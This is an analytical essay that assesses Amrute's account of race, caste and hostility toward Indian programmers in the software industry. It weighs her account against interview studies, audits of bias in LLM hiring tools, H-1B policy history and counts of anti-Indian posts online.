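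The interviews support Amrute's account of the division of labour. One person said that colleagues knew Indians worked long hours and "do not hesitate to give us work". Another felt qualified for high-impact projects but was left out of them, and attributed this to an unspoken sense that Indians are not American. The interviews also fit her distinction between what people say inside and outside the firm, because remarks such as "You are taking our jobs" came mostly from outside work.

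They fit productive diversity less well. Varma's interviewees heard comments about arranged marriages, sacred cows and vegetarianism, much as Rajeshwari did, but their colleagues mostly held these customs against them. The positive stereotypes were about technical work, education and effort, not knowledge of India.

Interviewers in the study asked directly which stereotypes exist about Indians, participants recruited one another, and Varma did not interview their American-born colleagues. The percentages therefore describe what these 40 people noticed and cannot establish how managers assigned projects.

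### Latent variables and proxies

Amrute borrows the term "latent variable" to explain how firms disown this sorting. A small example shows what statisticians mean by it. Suppose a firm gives applicants three programming tests and wants to know their underlying skill, *s*, which is the latent variable. A simple model treats each standardised score as

*xⱼ* = *λⱼs* + *εⱼ*

where *λⱼ* is how strongly test *j* reflects skill and *εⱼ* is chance. If skill is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their *λ*s. Say the correlations are 0.72 between tests 1 and 2, 0.63 between 1 and 3, and 0.56 between 2 and 3. Then *λ*₁ is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), or 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. The firm can now estimate each applicant's skill from the three scores. But if all three tests also reward fluent English, part of what the firm calls skill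 is fluency.

A firm knows which of its programmers come from India and which have temporary contracts, so nothing in Amrute's example is hidden in this way. Her example is closer to a correlation that a program learns through a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for race. Suppose the firm has hired 1,000 programmers, 200 of them from Indian universities. It put 160 of those 200 on temporary contracts, and 160 of the other 800. A program that learns from these records, with no data on race or nationality, will estimate an 80 percent chance of a temporary contract for a new applicant from an Indian university and a 20 percent chance for anyone else. Nobody wrote that rule into the program, which learned it from the firm's decisions. If recruiters follow the program's advice, next year's records will show the same pattern. They may well follow it, since *Linguistic Triggers of Gender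 and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 528 participants in which people followed the recommendations of a moderately biased AI up to 90 percent of the time.

Amrute's other latent variable is the racism that firms regard as external. A better term for it is the statistical term "exogenous variable", which means a variable whose value comes from outside the model. She and the firms disagree about whether racism is exogenous to the software industry.

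Legal scholars have long studied proxies. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but turns down people who went to a particular high school. Such features are hard to remove. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, programmers have no agreed definition of a racial proxy, and a person's online purchases can correlate with race more closely than their postcode does. Courts are also inconsistent, having accepted location and ancestry as proxies but not certain hairstyles that people closely associate with race. The problem is worse for Indian programmers, because birthplace, religion and language are much of what people mean when they call someone Indian.

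On latent variables, Amrute cites the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who writes about hiring software. Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, argues that automated decisions, which are supposed to remove human bias, sometimes replicate and amplify it. She proposes that if an employer fails to audit its hiring software for unequal results and correct them, courts could treat the failure as initial evidence of intent to discriminate. A firm could then no longer excuse a correlation as an accident it had never looked into.

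Amrute would probably not think an audit is enough. In her interview with Jennings in *Agency & Tech Colonialism*, she said that even methods that account for proxies can leave out who decided "what the important questions worth asking and answering are".

### Hiring software and Indian applicants

The hiring program in the example above is invented, but researchers have tested real language models on Indian job seekers. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues recorded video interviews with 100 people in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland, and 194 of the interviews were usable. They replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders and asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, to score them from 1 to 5 as a recruiter would. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. The median scores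 were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian group and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British and Irish group. After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and confident or hesitant wording, the British and Irish group still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

Rao and colleagues then put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts, varying the gender, region and caste that the names suggested, and had GPT-4o score the resulting 400 versions. Region and caste made no significant difference, and a small effect of gender did not hold up in follow-up tests. So something in the answers, rather than the names, lowered the Indian scores.

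Factors other than culture may explain the gap, however. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. A low score for a 19-year-old who has never had a job may be correct. The transcripts also came from speech-recognition software, which can be less accurate with non-Western accents. The study cannot separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gap was unfair.

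Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested caste on résumés for 14 kinds of job in India. They made 80 versions of each résumé, some with surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, and some with other surnames. Four models scored them out of 100. Surnames made no significant difference overall, but individual scores could differ sharply. One model gave an IT résumé 85 under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy", but after the researchers removed two required qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. Only Nadar was on the protected list, though in other cases the protected surname scored higher. Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah, which found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

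A much larger American audit included no Indian applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. The oldest model, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models did, and most slightly favoured Black-sounding names.

These studies concern who gets through the first stage of hiring. Amrute's complaint is about which jobs programmers get once they are hired. A test closer to her complaint would give a model several equally qualified programmers and ask who should design the product and who should debug it, or who should have the permanent contract.

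### When firms stop praising diversity

Amrute wrote when large American tech firms were advertising their commitment to diversity. In January 2025, Meta told staff it was ending its main diversity programmes. In February, less than eight years after Brown's reply to the memo, Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups and mentioned its position as a federal contractor. Writing for a legal group that opposes racial preferences, Culver (2025) notes in *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny* that a new executive order had revoked one from 1965 and significantly restricted race preferences in federal contracting. Apple's shareholders, however, voted that February to keep the company's programmes.

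In April 2025 another executive order directed federal agencies to stop enforcing the disparate impact rule where they could. Under this rule, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, regardless of intent. Banks et al. (2026), who cite the order, expect AI to recreate racial disparities without anyone intending it, and they want to strengthen the rule. For now, federal policy is moving away from the kind of audit Ajunwa proposes.

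Part of Amrute's argument does not depend on firms having diversity programmes. A firm can want temporary programmers with or without a vice-president for diversity, and the Berlin managers did not need a diversity programme to take an interest in Indian consumers. American programmes were aimed mainly at women and at Black and Hispanic staff, so ending them may change little for Indian engineers.

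Her explanation of how firms distance themselves from racism is more open to challenge, because it relies on their public commitment to diversity. A firm that drops this commitment needs another defence, such as saying that it hires purely on merit. Amrute could reply that race has adjusted again, but researchers would learn more by going back to the firms that ended their diversity programmes and checking whether moderators still remove a post like TwoIfBySea's within half an hour, and whether managers still ask Indian staff about India.

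### Caste among Indian programmers

The Berlin managers treated Indian programmers as one group, and Amrute mostly does too, although caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, divides them. She gives caste only a few words in the essay and more attention in her lecture for Microsoft.

The best-known American case began in 2020, when California's civil rights agency sued Cisco. It alleged that two higher-caste managers had discriminated against an engineer who was Dalit, from the group at the bottom of the caste order. In 2023 the agency dropped its claims against the managers but continued its case against the company. In February of that year, Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination.

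The Cisco allegations give good reason to doubt the remark that nobody racist could rise in a company with Indian managers. Indian managers may also recognise distinctions that their American colleagues miss. *Making the Elite* (2022), a study of elite hiring in India, argues that employers can rarely tell an applicant's caste from a written application, partly because naming customs vary by region. Caste is much more likely to emerge in a personal interview, when people talk about their backgrounds. Names are an unreliable guide for software too. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), models' accuracy at inferring caste varied widely between datasets, and the names of village leaders in Rajasthan had no consistent caste markers. Name-swapping tests such as those by Rao and Roy could therefore miss discrimination that starts with a conversation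 about family or home town.

There is little evidence on how common this is among Indian programmers in the United States. Varma's interviewees said American colleagues brought up caste as one of the traditions they associated with Indians, but the interviewers did not ask the interviewees about their own caste.

Caste resembles race as Amrute describes it, because people can sort others by inherited group without mentioning the group. But neither American stereotypes about Asians nor a firm's wish to look tolerant explains this sorting when Indian managers do it. Amrute would need to explain how a ranking from India operates inside an American company, and whether firms that employ temporary workers gain anything from it.

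## Hostility to Indian programmers outside the firm

The last cases in Amrute's essay concern what Indian programmers face outside the office. She starts with a website that collects readers' comments on articles about H-1B reform. She doesn't name the site, to avoid sending it more readers. One commenter claims that visa-holding Indians fill the offices of federal agencies and mortgage lenders, and complains about the smell. Another remembers few Indians in the late 1990s and says that by 2010 nearly every office had Indian or Middle Eastern names on its doors, while American citizens became temps. This commenter calls the companies responsible un-American and blames President Obama.

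A group that campaigns against the visa argues more soberly that trade agreements send some American jobs abroad and guest workers take many of those that remain. Amrute exchanged emails over two days with one of its organisers, a programmer at a medium-sized telecoms company in California. He had joined at about age 30 to meet other programmers. At the time, members mostly swapped tips about work. He said they turned to politics in 2001, after Congress raised the visa cap during mass layoffs.

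Amrute asked whether he worried that his views might lead to violence, and mentioned a recent killing in Kansas and the far-right marchers in Virginia the weekend before. He said no. He thought that if anything had led to violence, it was the visa programme, because it pushed Americans out of their jobs, and he said he knew of extreme hardship and perhaps suicides. When she pressed him, he said the group wanted to change the law, expose the Indian consultancies that use the visa most, and sue over violations, and that it had never advocated violence or even disrespect towards the workers. He asked whether she would blame CNN if violence followed its report on Americans who had lost their homes because of the visa.

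This is a coherent position. People can oppose a visa without hating those who hold it, and the outsourcing firms he objects to are the ones where economists agree that pay is low. The CNN question is also fair, since an accurate report of harm is not incitement. He is less convincing when he blames the visa for violence against its holders.

His account of the cap is partly wrong. The Portuguese translation gives the new figure as "2225.000", presumably a slip for 225,000, but Congress raised the cap to 195,000 in October 2000. A 1998 law had already raised it from 65,000 to 115,000. The 195,000 limit covered fiscal years 2001 to 2003 and then lapsed, so he is right that the cap was about three times its original level while programmers were losing their jobs. The basic cap is 65,000 again, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

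One of Amrute's examples is a video by a man in Ohio who described himself as a programmer. He followed Indian families around a suburban park, filming them on his phone and saying they had taken it over. He also wrote a 23-page document to go with the video, with captioned pictures of the visitors and their cars, all taken from behind. He complains about a Porsche and a BMW, about cricket replacing baseball, and about the empty Little League field next door. He says the children will take American jobs, and he accuses Ohio's political and business elites of arranging all this for money.

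Following the scholar Iyko Day, Amrute argues that such material blames Indian programmers for the workings of capitalism. Companies replace staff to save money, but the man in Ohio films the replacements. The talk of money, children and invasion presents individuals with rights as a mass that people might feel justified in removing.

### A near-perfect employee

In 2017 a gunman in Kansas killed Srinivas Kuchibhotla, an Indian engineer at the technology company Garmin. His boss described him to the *New York Times* as an almost perfect employee, technically excellent, easygoing and friendly. Amrute emphasizes how often the boss said "very". She takes the praise as an attempt to place Kuchibhotla among the good migrants, a category she found in the German debates, and argues that no amount of praise can permanently separate good migrants from bad ones. She also argues that such praise makes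 safety something migrants must earn and draws attention away from the industry's reliance on temporary staff.

The boss was talking about a colleague who had just died, and most people would have said something similar, so his words are poor evidence that the industry makes protection depend on merit. The killing is better evidence that being a good migrant protects nobody. Press reports at the time said the gunman told a bartender he had shot two Iranians. A man who mistook Indians for Iranians did not know whether they were good engineers. But his mistake also makes the software industry less relevant to the crime, although a friend of Kuchibhotla's who survived said the man had asked about their visas.

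Some newspapers suggested that material like the Ohio video fuelled crimes like this one. According to Amrute, the video circulated just after the killing, so this later spread cannot have contributed to it.

### The long tail

A search engine scores each page on how well it answers a query, then sorts the pages by score. Amrute mentions links from other sites, popularity and advertisers' payments as influences on the ranking. The engine keeps low-scoring pages available because one may be exactly what a particular person is looking for. A page that ranks 4,000th for "H-1B visa" may rank first for a phrase few people search for.

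In Amrute's comparison, the racist ideas that firms ban likewise stay in circulation. Moderators removed the message-board post about Indians' hygiene, but the same complaint was available on the anti-visa site. The comparison is loose, because deleting a post is not the same as ranking it low, and no single ranking covers both a company message board and a park in Ohio. But it does show how an idea's standing depends on the setting, since a remark that makes an employee lose their pseudonym at work can be popular on a site devoted to ending the visa.

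The bigger difficulty is responsibility. A search engine uses one procedure to produce both the top and the bottom of its list, so whoever runs it is responsible for both. Firms don't control a stranger's website in this way. For the comparison to implicate them, Amrute must show that the way they sort programmers helps produce the hostility. She shows that the same images appear inside and outside the firm, and that some of the hostile people are programmers. She concedes in her conclusion that Sid's remark about a bored techie would be weak support for a causal argument.

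Stereotypes about foreigners' smell are much older than software companies, so a post at work and a comment on a website could both draw on them without either influencing the other.

Her material supports a stronger argument than the one she makes. The people she quotes complain that employers replaced laid-off staff with visa holders, used consultancies, and turned permanent jobs into temporary ones. If firms had not hired this way, these critics would have had a different grievance or none, so firms have some part in the hostility. But this argument would be just as strong if the firms had chosen Indians purely for their skills and had never shown any interest in their culture.

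### Hate incidents around Seattle

Amrute's companion article *Immigrant Sensibilities in Tech Worlds*, published in *Cultural Anthropology* the same year, describes harassment in the suburbs around Microsoft's campus. Washington State's law on malicious harassment required an injury, damage to property or a reasonable fear of harm, as well as a motive such as race, so insults alone did not qualify. Officials called lesser cases "hate incidents", which police recorded to spot patterns but could not prosecute.

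At a meeting in a school gym in spring 2018, a community organiser showed slides of incidents that local people had reported to her. Someone had thrown coffee at a person leaving a café. Two men had jumped out of an SUV at a bus stop, demanded someone's immigration papers and asked whether that person had a green card or an H-1B. In the only case that might have been a hate crime, two men shouted racist and sexist abuse at a woman from their car and then tailgated her. A police chief said that a stranger who asked "Are you Hispanic or Muslim?" at a petrol station might be curious, and suggested answering and asking why the stranger wanted to know.

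The article's main figure, Philip, came from Taiwan and worked on software at a hospital. He told Amrute that people had followed him home and shone headlights through his window. Every day for more than two weeks, a man let his dog relieve itself at the edge of Philip's lawn. Philip put cheap cameras on his roof and complained to the city council, which did nothing. The night footage was grainy, but even clear footage would not have shown a racial motive, and the mess was just outside his property line.

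These cases support the essay's contrast between the office and the street better than the essay's own scenes do. Many workers told Amrute that they felt unsafe outside the office but safe and welcome in it, even though their visas held back their careers. The question at the bus stop shows that at least some harassers had work visas in mind, though the question at the petrol station had nothing to do with software.

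Amrute dates the increase in harassment to Donald Trump's rise in the 2016 election. One programmer had worked for a large software company for fifteen years without any racial abuse, until a passer-by smiled and told her that there was a new president and she would have to leave. She stayed indoors for three days. The visa cap was the same before and after the election, so national politics explains the timing better than anything firms did. The article also cites FBI records showing that hate crimes against Hindus had doubled since 2015, but it doesn't give the number of cases, which may have been small.

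Immigrants also use the idea of the good migrant. At another meeting, campaigners for more green cards said that Indians were highly skilled, paid their taxes and obeyed the law. In the following months, several people told Amrute that it was wrong for programmers to wait longer for residence than, for example, Uber drivers. This complicates the essay's account, in which the idea seems to come from governments and employers. These immigrants defend the idea even though it fails to protect them, partly because it is one of their few arguments for a green card.

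### Does the visa itself cause the anger?

According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), critics such as Steve Bannon and Stephen Miller say the H-1B displaces American workers and lowers wages. The journalist Tanul Thakur sees victims on both sides. The subtitle of his book on the visa, discussed in *The Dark Side of the H-1B Dream* (Vaishnav and Thakur, 2026), refers to "Exiled Americans" and "Enslaved Indians". If these critics are even partly right, some of the anger is a response to a real loss, and Amrute gives that possibility too little attention. Wage studies have not settled the average effect, but a programmer whose employer has replaced him with a contractor can feel wronged whatever that effect is.

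We need an account of race, though not necessarily Amrute's, to explain why someone would mock women's saris or resent a game of cricket. Losing a job can explain anger at an employer, a consultancy or Congress, but it doesn't explain these reactions.

### Counting hostile posts

Several groups have tried to measure the hostility since the essay appeared. In *Anti-Indian Hate on X* (2025), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, describes a surge in the last week of December 2024. It began after Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born technologist, as an adviser on AI, and grew after the politician Vivek Ramaswamy wrote a post about American "mediocrity" that was seen as a defence of hiring foreign engineers. The Center examined 128 posts with over 138 million views. According to the columnist Durai, X still displayed 125 of them in early January and had suspended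 one of the 85 accounts behind them.

For *Anti-Indian Racism on X*, a follow-up for the same think tank, Naik and Chopra (2025) collected 5,124 posts from 1 July to 7 September 2025 and kept the 680 with at least 1,500 views, which together had 281.2 million views. They put 474 posts, or 70 percent, in a category that combines job theft, invasion and calls for deportation. Another 121 consisted mainly of slurs and mockery, and 74 concerned a fatal crash in Florida involving a Sikh truck driver. The posts about the crash drew a third of all the views.

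The 70 percent is weaker support for Amrute's link between hostility and labour than it looks, because the search terms included "H1B scam", "Indians stealing jobs" and "Deport Indians", which partly produced the result. August had the highest monthly total, 381 posts, and Naik and Chopra call it the peak, but their September data cover only a week and contain 222 posts, or about 32 a day compared with 12 a day in August. Hostility was still rising when they stopped counting, before the government announced its new visa fee.

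The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), another American research group, covered all of 2025 in *From Policy Drift to Purity Grift* (March 2026). American Kahani's *Return of the Dotbusters?* gives its main results. Nearly 14,000 accounts published over 24,600 anti-Indian posts with at least ten likes each, which received more than 300 million views in total. The volume tripled during the year. NCRI blames a small network, and three accounts attracted over 10 percent of the likes and 20 percent of the reposts. But those three wrote only 525 of the posts, about 2 percent, and thousands of other accounts wrote the rest.

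Mullick (2026), in *Anti-South Asian hate rises across US online platforms*, reports that the think tank's latest study counts more than 500,000 hateful posts about South Asians on X over the eighteen months to June 2026. The studies use different search terms, periods and thresholds, so the difference between this count and the earlier 680 posts does not measure growth in hostility.

Posts also don't fully reflect what happens to people. American Kahani cites a February 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey in which a quarter of Indian American respondents said someone had called them a slur since the start of 2025. Nine percent reported being physically threatened and 4 percent reported being assaulted. These figures come without an earlier baseline, so they show that abuse is common but not that it has increased.

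### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for employers filing new H-1B petitions. Anti-Indian posts usually numbered 50 to 100 a day in NCRI's data, but rose to about 300 on 19 and 20 September. Most of the popular posts applauded the fee while abusing Indians, according to American Kahani.

Twenty states challenged the fee, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin vacated it nationwide, ruling that it was a tax Congress had not authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). The White House promised to appeal and pointed to a similar order that had survived in court (IANS, 2026, *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee*). On 24 July a federal appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling, which left the fee blocked (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B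 visa fee ruling*). Judges there found that the administration had not shown it was likely to prove its authority to charge the fee (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*).

The fee doesn't fit Amrute's account well. In her history, governments create temporary visas to supply employers with casual labour, but here a government tried to make that labour very expensive. The spike in posts also followed a restriction on hiring Indians, not a new wave of hiring. The annual visa cap did not change in 2025, so it cannot explain why the number of hostile posts tripled that year. The appointment of Krishnan, the tariff dispute between India and the United States, the truck crash and the fee all fit the timing better.

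The essay is better at explaining the content of the posts. NCRI's data include many posts that accuse Indians of being too successful and of stealing American jobs, whereas people hostile to Somali immigrants in Minneapolis more often call them a drain on public money. This is the pattern Amrute describes, in which the skills that make programmers valuable to a firm are held against them outside it. The firms' hiring may explain why so much of the anger is about jobs and visas, even if politics explains when it breaks out.

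Much of the recent violence has nothing to do with software. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Rising Tide of Anti-South Asian Hate in the United States* (2026) lists a nurse beaten by a patient in Florida, a Muslim mall worker stabbed in Utah and a Sikh truck driver stabbed 17 times in Wyoming. Police say a jammed gun prevented a 19-year-old from carrying out a mass shooting at a Hindu temple near Chicago in October 2026. NPR's *From 'model minority' to target, anti-Indian hate on the rise* (2026) quotes Chopra, who attributes the broader change to anti-immigrant populism, economic anxiety and the growing political visibility of Indian Americans. That explanation would account for attacks like these without any theory of how tech firms assign work.

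The view counts are also a problem for the essay's account of the long tail, in which racist ideas survive among low-ranked results that few people see. The posts about the truck crash averaged nearly 1.3 million views each, on a platform whose software ranks posts for its users, so the ideas in them are no longer in the tail.
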